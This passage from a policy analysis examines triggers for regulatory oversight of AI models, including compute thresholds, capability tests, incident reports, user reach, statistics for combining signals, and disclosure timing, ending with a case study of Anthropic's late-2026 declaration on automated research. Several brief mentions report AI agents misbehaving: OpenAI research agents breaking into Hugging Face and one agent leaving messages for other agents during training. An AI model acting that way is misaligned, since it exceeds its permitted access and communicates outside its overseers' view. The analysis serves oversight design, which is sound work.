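This method, which ecologists use to count fish, assumes that the two searches are independent. If both miss the same well-hidden incidents, the estimate will be too low. The method still gives the regulator a detection rate to judge separately from the number of incidents. A developer may need help with its safeguards if both figures are high, but it needs an inspection if both are low.

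The legal consequences of reporting also matter. The Commission's reporting template states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal. A trigger could go further and increase oversight of a developer for an incident it concealed, or for one grave enough to act as a bypass criterion, but not for the number of minor events it voluntarily reported. Otherwise, the easiest way to stay below the threshold is to stop monitoring for incidents.

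### Reach

User numbers are a separate signal. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, defines reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model. It proposes a trigger under which developers above certain levels would report their user numbers, counting access through both apps and programming interfaces (APIs), which let other companies build the model into their own products.

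Annex XIII's presumption of high impact at 10,000 registered business users is a crude measure because it counts a sole trader and a bank as one user each. If 12,000 firms with ten staff each register for a model, it meets the presumption with at most 120,000 people using it. A model with 4,000 business customers does not meet it, even if one of them has built the model into an app with 30 million users.

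Counting people avoids that mistake but is harder. The same person may use a model through three different apps, and the developer may see only the three companies' accounts. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without registering. A count of direct users also leaves out people who are affected by the model but don't use it, such as job applicants whose applications an employer screens with it.

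A model's number of users best predicts harms that build up across many ordinary users. Fernandez Llorca and colleagues give bias as an example, and point out that such risks arise in widely used models whether or not they are at the technological frontier. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in 100,000 each year, it harms 2,000 people a year with 200 million users, and one person every two years with 50,000. Sharing a model also makes mistakes less independent. When hundreds of employers use the same one, they may all reject an applicant it misjudges.

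The relation is different for deliberate misuse, because one user may be enough to cause harm. If a model could enable an attack, and one user in 10 million has the will and the means to carry it out, the chance that the users include at least one such person is about 0.1% with 10,000 users, 63% with 10 million and almost 100% with 100 million. The number of users therefore matters for misuse only if the model has the dangerous ability, and beyond a certain point more users add hardly any risk.

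Reach fails completely as a signal for models that a company uses only internally. The research model that drove the Hugging Face breach had no registered business users and no users from the public, so its reach was zero on either European measure. A laboratory could run thousands of copies of such a model, with access to the laboratory's own code and credentials, and its reach would still be zero.

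A regulator could also measure internal use by the hours that agents work, the systems they can reach and the computing power they consume. The California bills introduced in December 2026 take steps in this direction. AB 1 would require developers to assess severe threats before using a model internally, according to Newsweek, and SB 27 would require monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among research, risk reduction and customers. Neither bill would reveal what a particular agent was doing, but they would make it visible when a model with no customers was using a large share of a laboratory's computers.

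## The arithmetic of combining signals

Compute, capability tests, incidents and user numbers each miss some dangerous models and flag some harmless ones. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) suggests that thresholds based jointly on compute and evaluation results may bring Pareto improvements, meaning fewer errors of one kind without more of the other. Any improvement depends on how a rule combines the signals and whether they tend to be wrong about the same models. Doctors face the same problem when they combine blood tests and scans, so most of the formulas come from medical statistics.

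An invented example shows how the formulas work. Of 100 models, 10 warrant escalation, and a regulator has three signals.

| Signal | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Correct escalations | False escalations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 0.90 | 0.30 | 9 | 27 | 25% |
| Capability test | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | 9 | 47% |
| Incidents | 0.30 | 0.02 | 3 | 1.8 | 63% |

Nobody has measured these rates for real models. The fractions are averages over many groups of 100.

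### "And" and "or"

Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, give the formulas for two tests whose errors are independent. Independence here means that when one signal misses a dangerous model, the other is no more likely than usual to miss it too, and likewise for false alarms on harmless models. Writing s for sensitivity and f for the false-alarm rate:

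> "and": sensitivity = s₁ × s₂; false-alarm rate = f₁ × f₂
>
> "or": sensitivity = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂); false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)

If the regulator requires both compute and a positive capability test, sensitivity is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the false-alarm rate is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. The rule escalates 7.2 dangerous models and 2.7 harmless ones, so its precision is 73%. If either signal is enough, sensitivity rises to 0.98, but the false-alarm rate rises to 0.37. The rule then escalates 9.8 dangerous models and 33.3 harmless ones, and its precision drops to 23%.

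Neither rule can be a Pareto improvement on the capability test alone, whatever the rates, because "and" can only remove escalations and "or" can only add them.

A regulator can get better results by moving the thresholds as well as combining the signals. Suppose a lower compute threshold has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.4, and an easier pass mark on the capability test gives 0.9 and 0.2. Each signal alone now flags more harmless models than before, but requiring both gives a sensitivity of 0.855 and a false-alarm rate of 0.08, which are both better than the original capability test's 0.80 and 0.10. A legislator who adds a capability condition to an existing compute threshold should consider lowering that threshold at the same time.

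The choice between "and" and "or" also affects how easily a developer can avoid the rule on purpose. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four techniques for building a model with frontier capabilities while staying below a compute threshold:

- fine-tuning a smaller model that someone has already trained
- reusing components of existing models
- expanding an existing model
- using more compute when the model answers than would normally be efficient

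Under an "and" rule, a developer who uses one of these methods avoids oversight entirely, however badly the model does on the capability test. Under an "or" rule, the developer would also have to defeat the test.

### Counting and weighting

With three signals, a rule can require any two. If the errors are independent:

> sensitivity = s₁s₂ + s₁s₃ + s₂s₃ − 2s₁s₂s₃

The false-alarm rate has the same form, with f in place of s. In the example, sensitivity is 0.72 + 0.27 + 0.24 − 0.43 = 0.80, and the false-alarm rate is 0.037.

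| Rule | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Correct escalations | False escalations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and capability | 0.72 | 0.03 | 7.2 | 2.7 | 73% |
| Compute or capability | 0.98 | 0.37 | 9.8 | 33.3 | 23% |
| Any two of three | 0.80 | 0.037 | 8.0 | 3.3 | 71% |
| All three | 0.22 | 0.0006 | 2.2 | 0.05 | 98% |
| Any one of three | 0.99 | 0.38 | 9.9 | 34.4 | 22% |

The two-of-three rule catches almost as many dangerous models as the capability test alone, with about a third of the false escalations. The all-three rule has excellent precision but misses nearly 80% of dangerous models, because few of them have had an incident.

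A weighted score allows for the fact that some signals are stronger evidence than others. The right weight comes from the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often a result occurs among dangerous models than among harmless ones:

> likelihood ratio of a positive result = s / f
>
> likelihood ratio of a negative result = (1 − s) / (1 − f)

A positive result multiplies the odds that a model warrants escalation by 3 for compute, 8 for capability and 15 for incidents. A negative result multiplies them by 0.14, 0.22 and 0.71, respectively. If errors are independent, the regulator can combine the signals by multiplying the starting odds of 10 to 90, or 1/9, by the factor for each result. For a model above the compute threshold with a positive capability test and no incidents, the odds are 1/9 × 3 × 8 × 0.71 = 1.9, or a 66% chance that it warrants escalation.

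| Compute | Capability | Incident | Combined likelihood ratio | Chance that the model warrants escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 360 | 98% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 17 | 66% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 17 | 66% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 10 | 53% |
| No | Yes | No | 0.8 | 8% |
| Yes | No | No | 0.5 | 5% |
| No | No | Yes | 0.5 | 5% |
| No | No | No | 0.02 | 0.3% |

The best rule escalates from the top of this list down until it reaches the number of false escalations the regulator will accept. The Neyman-Pearson lemma guarantees that no other rule using the same signals catches a larger number of dangerous models for the same number of false escalations. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* explains that a risk score from logistic regression, a standard method for estimating probabilities, puts cases in the same order.

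The theorem holds for the true likelihood ratio of each combination of signals. Multiplying the signals' separate ratios gives the true ratio only if their errors are independent. *Merging microarray data from separate breast cancer studies* used a score built this way to predict patient outcomes. It warns that independence is "surely violated in practice", though the score still worked well on new data.

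Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each signal contributes points to a total. In the example, a positive result adds 3.0 more points than a negative one for compute, 3.6 for capability and 3.0 for incidents. These weights are so close that any cut-off between 3.6 and 6.1 points requires at least two positive signals. The two-of-three rule is therefore the best possible rule here at its level of sensitivity. If the weights were less equal, counting the positive signals would work less well than adding up their points.

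When an incident is reported but neither the compute nor the capability signal has triggered, the chance that the model warrants escalation is only 5%, so a single incident is weak grounds for a bypass. For an incident alone to raise that chance to 50%, it would need a likelihood ratio of about 280. For example, if this type of incident occurred in 30% of dangerous models, it could occur in only about one in 1,000 harmless ones. A regulator might still allow a bypass at a lower probability when the possible harm is very large, but "any reported incident" would be much too loose a criterion.

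### Screen first, then confirm

A rule can apply its signals in sequence, checking compute first and testing only the models above the threshold. Böttcher and colleagues show that a sequence has the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate as applying both tests to every case and requiring both to be positive, but needs fewer tests.

In the example, 36 models exceed the compute threshold, so the regulator runs 36 capability tests instead of 100. Testing capability first would escalate the same models but require all 100 tests, which makes little sense when a compute total takes almost no work to obtain. Sequencing also saves work under an "or" rule, but less, because the regulator must test the 64 models that did not exceed the compute threshold.

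A screen can hide the cases it misses because they never reach the later test. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, warn that error rates calculated from a sequence of tests are generally biased if the analysis ignores how patients reached the later test. A regulator that tested only models above the compute threshold would have the same problem. Every dangerous model in its records would be above the threshold, so the threshold would appear to miss none.

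The regulator could test a random sample of models below the threshold to estimate how many dangerous ones it is missing, but it would need several years of samples. If it tests 10 of the 64, it has only a 16% chance of including the one dangerous model.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest that several thresholds could each be sufficient to require an audit, one based on general capabilities and others on specific risks. They also describe "triaging", in which technically knowledgeable regulators can quickly grant exemptions. Together, these amount to an "or" rule followed by a human check. In the example, the "or" rule on compute and capability escalates 43 models. If reviewers then exempt 80% of the harmless ones and mistakenly exempt 5% of the dangerous ones, 9.3 dangerous models and 6.7 harmless ones remain. Sensitivity is 93% and precision 58%,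 which many regulators would prefer to the "and" rule's 72% and 73%. These results depend on the reviewers' accuracy, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that each such method has its own challenges.

### When signals make the same mistakes

All these results assume independent errors, which is doubtful for compute and capability. Heim and Koessler say that increases in capability largely stem from increases in training compute. A large, well-trained model may therefore exceed the compute threshold and also do well on a biology exam, so both signals would flag it for much the same reason, even if it would be no real help to someone making a weapon.

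The formula for "and" then needs an extra term. With ρ for the correlation between the two signals' false alarms:

> false-alarm rate = f₁f₂ + ρ × √(f₁(1 − f₁) × f₂(1 − f₂))

*Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs* applies the same correction to combined blood and faecal tests for paratuberculosis, a gut disease, in French sheep. In the AI example, the square root is 0.137, so a correlation of 0.4 raises the false-alarm rate from 0.03 to 0.085. The rule then escalates 7.6 harmless models instead of 2.7. Sensitivity stays at 0.72 throughout the table.

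| Correlation of false alarms | Share of the capability test's false alarms that compute repeats | False escalations | Precision of "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 2.7 | 73% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 5.2 | 58% |
| 0.4 | 85% | 7.6 | 48% |
| 0.51 (the maximum) | 100% | 9.0 | 44% |

Compute raises three times as many false alarms as capability, so the two sets of false alarms can never match exactly, and their correlation cannot exceed 0.51. At a correlation of 0.4, the combined rule's precision is about 48%, barely above the 47% of the capability test alone, and it catches 7.2 dangerous models instead of 8. Above about 0.44, adding the compute condition lowers precision because it removes hardly any false escalations but still removes some correct ones.

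If the false alarms of the compute and capability signals correlate at 0.4 and incidents remain independent, the precision of a rule requiring any two of the three signals falls from 71% to 50%. Most of the rule's escalations come from compute and capability signals firing together, which is weaker evidence when their false alarms are correlated.

If the two signals are correlated among the dangerous models, they tend to catch the same ones, so "and" misses fewer of them and "or" catches fewer than if the signals were independent. A correlation of 0.4 raises the sensitivity of "and" from 0.72 to 0.77 and lowers that of "or" from 0.98 to 0.93. A second signal helps to the extent that its errors differ from the first's, and its accuracy when used alone is a poor guide to how much they differ.

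Medical data show how much a small correlation can matter. Newman and Kohn (2018), in *Multiple tests and multivariable decision rules*, use ultrasound results from 5,556 fetuses to combine two signs of Down syndrome, a thick fold of fluid at the neck and an absent nasal bone. Multiplying the signs' likelihood ratios, 7 and 27.8, gives 194, which would raise a 6% chance of Down syndrome to 92.5%. The actual ratio for fetuses with both signs was 68.8, which raises it to 81%.

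Newman and Kohn suggest that the two signs shared a cause, because some healthy fetuses develop slowly and so show both. From their figures, about 12 healthy fetuses would have had both signs if the signs were independent, but 36 did. The correlation between the signs among healthy fetuses works out at only about 0.1, but it tripled the number of false alarms in which both signs appeared.

Even a measured correlation can be misleading. *Performance Assessment of Coupled Tests* (Chiecchio, Malvano and colleagues, 1994) combined two hormone tests for thyroid disease. With nine healthy people for every sick one, requiring both tests to be positive would have given a precision of 96% if their errors were independent. The measured precision was 82%. A model that included the average correlation among healthy people, 0.28, still predicted 90%. The false alarms come from unusual healthy people near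 the cut-offs, and the average did not describe them.

The gap also grew as the disease became rarer. With 81 healthy people for every sick one, the independence assumption predicted a precision of 74%, but the precision in the data was 35%. AI regulators are also looking for rare cases, so they should measure how often two signals flag the same harmless models near the thresholds, rather than the correlation across all models, which is easier to calculate but much less useful.

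Shared information is a particular problem for the seven unweighted criteria in Annex XIII of the EU AI Act. Heim and Koessler note that, for a given design and an efficient training run, compute largely implies both the number of parameters and the amount of data. If an official counted how many criteria a model meets, and the model met these three, the count would include mostly the same information three times.

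### Two-of-three voting in industry

Engineers use the same arithmetic for the safety systems that shut down chemical plants and power stations in an emergency. A missed emergency can kill people, while an unnecessary shutdown is expensive and sometimes dangerous. Many plants therefore install three sensors and shut down when any two detect an emergency. Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of missing an emergency and a 1% chance of raising a false alarm on a given day.

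| Arrangement | Missed emergency | Unnecessary shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two | 0.01% | 2% |
| Both of two | 2% | 0.01% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Two-of-three voting reduces both errors by a factor of more than 30, again assuming that the sensors err independently. Engineers call an event that disables several sensors together a common-cause failure. If 5% of each sensor's misses come from something that disables all three, such as a calibration mistake that a technician repeats on each, the chance of a missed emergency rises from 0.03% to about 0.08%. Most of that 0.08% comes from common causes, and adding a fourth or fifth sensor would not reduce that part.

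In November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed off Perpignan in France during a test flight, killing all seven people on board. The aircraft had three sensors measuring the angle of the wing to the airflow. Water had entered two of them when workers rinsed the aircraft without following the proper procedure, and the water froze in flight. The two sensors stuck at similar values, so the flight computers accepted their readings and rejected the correct one from the third.

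For AI triggers, the developer is the most likely common cause of error. If a company reports its own compute, runs its own capability tests and keeps its own incident log, carelessness or dishonesty can make all three signals wrong. Three signals from separate sources therefore give better protection than five from the developer. A cloud provider could confirm the compute, outside testers could run the capability tests, and victims could report incidents, as Hugging Face did before OpenAI knew its agents had broken in.

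### The JRC's dual trigger

The closest European proposal to a composite trigger is the "dual-trigger" framework in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025). This is another study for the JRC, by a co-author of the general capability index described earlier. The framework does not use compute as a signal and instead combines high general capabilities with harmful propensities. Safety benchmarks would measure these propensities, which are tendencies to produce dangerous content or behaviour.

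Vanschoren recommends classifying models on "a combination" of the two signals but doesn't say whether a model must show both or just one. Suppose the capability test keeps its earlier rates and a safety benchmark has a sensitivity of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, with independent errors. An "and" rule would escalate about 6 of the 100 models, including 4.8 dangerous ones. An "or" rule would escalate about 26, including 9.2 dangerous ones. Choosing "or" over "and" would therefore more than quadruple the workload and nearly double the sensitivity.

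Vanschoren's reasoning favours an "or" rule. Vanschoren argues that models below the frontier can still pose serious risks, and that safety benchmarks can identify them regardless of general intelligence. An "and" rule would miss those models. An "or" rule also fits the AI Act better. Under Article 51, high-impact capabilities are enough for classification, so a frontier model could not escape it just by doing well on a safety benchmark, unless its developer used the result in a rebuttal. For less capable models, the Commission could consider safety results when deciding whether to designate them.

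The study also describes a two-tier procedure, which is more specific. All general-purpose models would take inexpensive capability tests and a quick check for manipulation and loss of control. The detailed safety tests would follow for some of them:

> detailed safety tests = capability above a minimum OR a red flag in the quick check OR use in a high-risk domain

This screen has exceptions. A medical model of modest ability would still go on to the detailed tests, so the design catches some models that a pure capability screen would miss. However, the tiers determine which models take the safety tests, and Vanschoren does not specify what result would lead to classification. If only a bad result counts, the procedure still combines its criteria with "and", because a model must both be selected for the tests and do badly on them.

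How much the second trigger adds depends on what the safety benchmarks measure. Measures of propensity could have different errors from measures of ability, which would make them useful in combination. But Vanschoren's list of benchmarks for loss of control includes METR's time horizon, which measures ability by the length of task that an AI agent can complete with 50% reliability. The cybersecurity benchmarks also include tests of offensive skill. If the safety signal consists largely of tests like these, it will repeat many of the capability signal's mistakes.

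The benchmarks also need work before a law can depend on them. Vanschoren describes them as immature and incomplete, and reports that many models fail more than 10% of the prompts in AI Luminate, a test from the industry group MLCommons. A cut-off at 10% would therefore flag many models without showing which ones could cause serious harm.

### Matching duties to signals

Heim and Koessler propose that crude signals should trigger light, provisional duties, while better signals can support more burdensome, definitive ones. They add that stricter duties should, other things equal, have higher thresholds.

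The example gives the rule a number. Suppose a duty brings a benefit B when it applies to a dangerous model and costs C when it applies to a harmless one. It is worth imposing if:

> correct escalations × B > false escalations × C

With 9 correct escalations and 27 false ones, the compute-only trigger is worthwhile if the benefit of a correct escalation, B, is more than three times the cost of a false one, C. For "compute and capability", B must exceed about 0.4 times C if the errors are independent, or about 1.1 times C if the false alarms correlate at 0.4. A notification that costs a company $10,000 is easy to justify on compute alone, because it only has to be worth more than $30,000 when the model is dangerous. A $2 million audit would have to be worth more than $6 million.

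This test is arguably too easy to pass when harms are catastrophic. An audit that reduced the chance of a $10 billion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $10 million, so even a crude signal would justify it. The burden on companies is therefore seldom the strongest argument for narrowing the trigger when duties are cheap. The shortage of auditors is a better argument, since a trigger based on compute alone would give them 36 models to audit.

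As an exception, Heim and Koessler would accept heavier duties based on compute alone if the threshold is so high that it affects only a few wealthy companies. Compute and revenue trigger Illinois's annual audits, and neither measures danger directly. But the audits arguably fall within this exception, because the $500 million revenue test keeps the number of companies small.

### When a test has not been run

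The arithmetic so far assumes that every signal has a value, but in practice many will be missing, often because it is too early to test a model or see how it behaves in use. Before release, a two-of-three rule on compute, capability and incidents therefore works as an "and" rule on compute and capability. Before testing, the rule cannot escalate anything because only the compute signal is available.

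A composite trigger needs a default for missing results. Suppose that the rule requires both the compute and capability signals, whose errors are independent, and that half of the 100 models, chosen at random, have no capability test.

| An untested model counts as | Correct escalations | False escalations | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 3.6 | 1.4 | 36% | 73% |
| Positive | 8.1 | 14.9 | 81% | 35% |

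Counting untested models as negative halves the rule's sensitivity but leaves its precision unchanged, so a regulator who looked only at precision would miss the problem. Counting untested models as positive makes the result for that half depend on compute alone.

Gaps in real test results are unlikely to be random, because a developer who suspects a bad result has a reason not to test. If the developers of all ten dangerous models declined to test, the negative default would catch none of them and the positive default would still catch nine. The positive default also gives developers of harmless models a reason to test, because a negative result would free them from the duties.

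A weighted score can handle a missing capability test result by adding no points. An untested model above the compute threshold would then have a 25% chance of warranting escalation, compared with 73% after a positive test and 7% after a negative one. But if the rule escalates only above 50%, it still treats the untested model as if it had passed. Adding no points is also correct only when missing results are equally common among dangerous and harmless models. If developers of dangerous models are twice as likely to skip the test, a missing result has a likelihood ratio of 2, and the chance rises from 25% to 40%.

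Likewise, on a form with a single box for "no incidents", a developer that monitors its models and finds nothing would look the same as one that does not monitor them.

Regulators also need to know when a result is missing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites earlier AI policy in New York as evidence that a rule may fail through widespread "null compliance" if companies decide for themselves whether it covers them. An outsider who finds no published result then cannot tell whether the company was exempt or ignored the rule. Requiring every company that might be covered to file a short declaration, even if it claims exemption, would at least help distinguish these cases.

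The AI Act's rebuttable presumption already treats models above its compute threshold as positive by default, while models below it are in practice treated as negative. Heim and Koessler's principle suggests a milder version for untested models. A model above the compute threshold could start with light duties and a fixed date for its capability test. If the date passed without a result, the rule would count the test as positive and impose heavier duties, which the developer could later remove by showing through a test that the model did not warrant them.

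## Timing: early warning against premature disclosure

A test result is often missing because it is too early to have one. A regulator that waits for every signal gets better evidence but may get it too late to use.

### When each signal becomes available

The table follows an invented model that takes ten weeks to pretrain, with week 0 as the start of pretraining.

| Week | Stage | What a regulator could learn |
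|---|---|---|
| −4 to −1 | The developer commits chips to the run | Planned compute |
| 0 to 10 | Pretraining | Compute used so far, training loss, rough scores for unfinished versions |
| 10 to 16 | Post-training | Capability scores, which keep changing |
| 14 onwards | Staff and internal agents use the model | Internal incidents, any effect on the speed of research |
| 18 onwards | Release | Number of users, incidents among customers |

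Real development is less orderly. In the Hugging Face case, one of OpenAI's agents left its first message for other agents during a training run, so evidence of misbehaviour can arrive before the final test scores. Some models never reach the last row because the developer keeps them for its own use. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) names the day most of a company's employees get access to a model as one of the most useful dates for an evaluator, but people outside the company see only launches.

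The EU's notification duty applies near the top of the table. Article 52 of the AI Act gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission, counted from when its model meets the compute threshold or when the developer knows that it will. Erben and colleagues reason that developers would typically know one to three weeks before the final pretraining run, because companies plan carefully before spending so much money. A developer that knows three weeks ahead must notify the Commission at least a week before training starts, while one that knows only a week ahead can wait until a week after it starts.

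Erben and colleagues recommend three notices instead of one. The developer would send the first when it decides how much compute to allocate, a fuller one when training ends, and another when the model is final. They estimate that the compute decision comes three to four weeks before training, which is slightly earlier than their other estimate. They inferred both from the little that companies publish about their planning.

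The first notice would contain the number and type of chips, the expected length of the run, how fully the developer expects to use the chips, and the basic design of the model. Erben and colleagues admit that this information has "limited value for risk-assessment purposes", because there is no trained model to assess, but it would still help with planning. If a regulator needs four weeks to find testers and set up computers, a notice in week −3 lets it finish preparing long before the hypothetical model has its first full scores. If the regulator first hears of the model at release, its tests start four weeks after the public gets access.

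Inspectors can also compare the early figures with the final compute total. But staged notices rely on a training run having a clear beginning and end, and fewer runs do as developers train in several stages or update a model continuously. For these developers, a notice every three months might work better than one tied to a run.

### Two ways to disclose too soon

A disclosure can be premature because the evidence is unreliable. Suppose a small trial in week 12 suggests that a model helps novices with a biological protocol. The regulator delays the release, and a larger trial in week 20 finds no effect. The developer has lost two weeks of sales, and officials will find it harder to persuade anyone next time.

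Accurate evidence can also do harm if too many people see it. A public notice that a model escaped from its test environment may show attackers where the weakness is before anyone has fixed it. Details of a training method can help a competitor build an equally dangerous model sooner. A frightening headline can cause alarm that officials cannot calm.

More testing reduces the risk that a regulator will act on an unreliable result, but it does little to protect trade secrets. A confidential notice protects those secrets, but the regulator who receives it can still act on an unreliable result.

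### The break-even probability

How sure should a developer be before it discloses a possible danger? Let p be the probability that the danger is real, C the cost of a needless disclosure, and L the loss from delay if the danger is real and the warning comes late. Disclosing now has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and waiting has an expected cost of p × L. Disclosure is the better choice when:

> p × L > (1 − p) × C

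Moving the terms in p to one side gives p × (C + L) > C, so the break-even probability is:

> p* = C / (C + L)

If a late warning does nine times as much harm as a needless one (L = 9, C = 1), the disclosure threshold p* is 0.1. The developer should then disclose a danger even if it thinks there is only a 10% chance that the danger is real.

| Kind of notice | C | L | p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 1 | 9 | 10% |
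| Confidential | 0.2 | 9 | 2.2% |
| Public, with a decisive test due in a few days | 1 | 1 | 50% |

Confidential notice lowers C because a false alarm does less damage when only a few officials hear about it. A lower C gives a lower p*, which justifies giving notice earlier, when the evidence is weaker. In the earlier invented figures for combining signals, a model above the compute threshold with no capability test had a 25% chance of warranting escalation, which is enough for public notice under the values in the first row. A model above the threshold that had passed its capability test and had no incidents had a 5% chance, which is enough only for confidential notice.

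The last row shows that L depends on the length of the wait. It makes sense to hold back a public warning for three days until a test finishes, but much less sense to hold it back for three months.

In this formula, the disclosing party pays C only if the alarm is false. Exposing a secret costs the same whether the alarm is false or not, so it needs a separate term, S, which the developer pays in either case:

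> p* = (C + S) / (C + L)

With S = 3 and the other costs unchanged, the break-even probability for a public notice rises from 10% to 40%. If S is larger than L, publication is never worthwhile, even when the danger is certain. A confidential notice with a 5% chance of leaking has an expected S of only 0.15, so with C at 0.2, p* is 3.8%. The argument for a confidential channel is that without one, a regulator might hear nothing about a danger that is 30% likely, which is below the threshold for a public notice but well above the threshold for a confidential one.

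C stays low only if the regulator's first response is mild. If a confidential notice can lead straight to an order to halt training, a confidential false alarm will harm the developer nearly as much as a public one. This is another reason to attach only light duties to early, crude signals.

The formula also shows why the decision can't be left to the developer alone. The developer bears all of C and S, while other people suffer most of L. If the developer bears only a third of the loss from delay, its own L is 3 and its break-even probability for publication is (1 + 3)/(1 + 3), or 100%. It would publish only when certain, even though the break-even probability for society as a whole is 40%.

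### Anthropic's declaration

In November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met one of its own safety thresholds because of what it expected to happen. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the threshold, which concerns the automation of AI research. Version 3.4, in effect since July, was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. The threshold is a composite trigger:

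> threshold met = (models could replace all research staff at competitive cost) OR (progress doubles, as observed or expected, AND automation plausibly explains much of the doubling AND the trend seems likely to accelerate further)

Progress doubles when a company makes two years' worth of normal progress in one. In the policy's example, compute and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold improvement overall, so a doubled year would bring an 81-fold improvement. Anthropic must compare its progress with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest rate it sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.

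The word "expected" is there because the observations come late. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that by the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the company has already done the research that produced it. Zinner compares successive versions of the prospectus Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, which show how quickly the company's position changed.

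| Date, 2026 | What Anthropic disclosed |
|---|---|
| August | AI is speeding up progress, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | It may recognise a significant acceleration only afterwards |
| 2 November | This has already happened in the past, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not meet the threshold, though this is uncertain |
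| 10 November | It has met the threshold, on the basis of future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two statements are compatible because the first was about one model and the second was about the pace of the whole company's research. A rule that covered only individual models would have had nothing to escalate on 10 November, which is a reason to attach some triggers to companies.

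It is less clear that the declaration was early. On 5 November, after eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR published an assessment of the company's progress and a review of its August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk but found that they had plausibly crossed the threshold already. If so, the declaration came 118 days late. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed it by July. But Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), thought Anthropic had crossed it before the company said so.

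The August report shows how much information a yes-or-no threshold can hide. Anthropic said publicly that the acceleration was below a factor of 2. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that an overall factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Brinsa reports METR's view that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was accurate, but it omitted how close the estimate was to the threshold, which was the most useful information about it.

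The break-even formula can be applied to METR's figures. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main benchmark estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Assuming a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with that interval's width, the chance that the true figure is above 2 is about 37% if the curve is centred on the estimate and about 56% if it is centred on the middle of the interval. These percentages are only a rough guide because the interval covers uncertainty in the models' scores but not in METR's other choices, which move the estimate anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and because METR's baseline may differ from the one in Anthropic's policy.

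On the invented figures above, publication breaks even at a probability of 40%, so a range of 37% to 56% makes it a close decision. But confidentially telling a regulator would have been justified even at 10%, well below what the private August report implied.

Anthropic's policy does not attach a probability to "expect", so one executive might apply it at 30% and another at 80%, and both would be following the policy. A legal trigger based on expectation would need a specific probability threshold, and the formula suggests that the threshold should be low for a confidential notice.

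### What the redactions cost

Forecasts are harder to check than observations, and here outsiders could check neither very well. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, describing the redactions as removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny, METR could not describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Zinner notes that the prospectus doesn't fill this gap, because it doesn't identify the future models, the expected acceleration or the date.

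The redactions have a stronger justification than a company's usual claim of confidentiality, because if the danger is that AI research is moving too fast, publishing methods that speed it up would add to the danger. But the same information was commercially valuable, and Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was preparing for what could be the largest share offering in history. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can tell how much of the redacted material was dangerous and how much was only commercially valuable.

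METR secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them, so readers at least know where the gaps are. METR had less control over the scope of the work. Bot Mutiny reports that, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

Outside review had already proved useful in May, when METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because of the size and wording of a staff survey. Readers could have criticised the survey from the February report alone, but they cannot judge the November declaration without the forecasts behind it.

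A British parliamentary committee has since tested whether confidential notice can solve the problem. Its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for the full METR report on 27 November. Pip White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify and called this "a trade-off". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a copy in confidence by 11 December.

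Byrne's second request answers most of Anthropic's stated objection, because only a handful of people would learn the information through a committee, rather than every competitor. The information could still leak, and that risk may be higher with a committee of politicians than with a specialist regulator that has secure offices. In the formula, a leak would have to be very likely before the expected S approached the harm from publication. Mowshowitz also wants the US Congress to see the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

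A regulator could also ask the developer to deposit its forecasts in a sealed file, each with a probability and a date. For example, someone could score the forecast "We put a 60% chance on progress doubling by March" in April. The regulator could publish the file a year or two later, when most of the methods in it would be out of date. If a developer's 60% forecasts came true 90% of the time, the developer would have been understating the danger, and the regulator could lower the level at which the developer must give notice.

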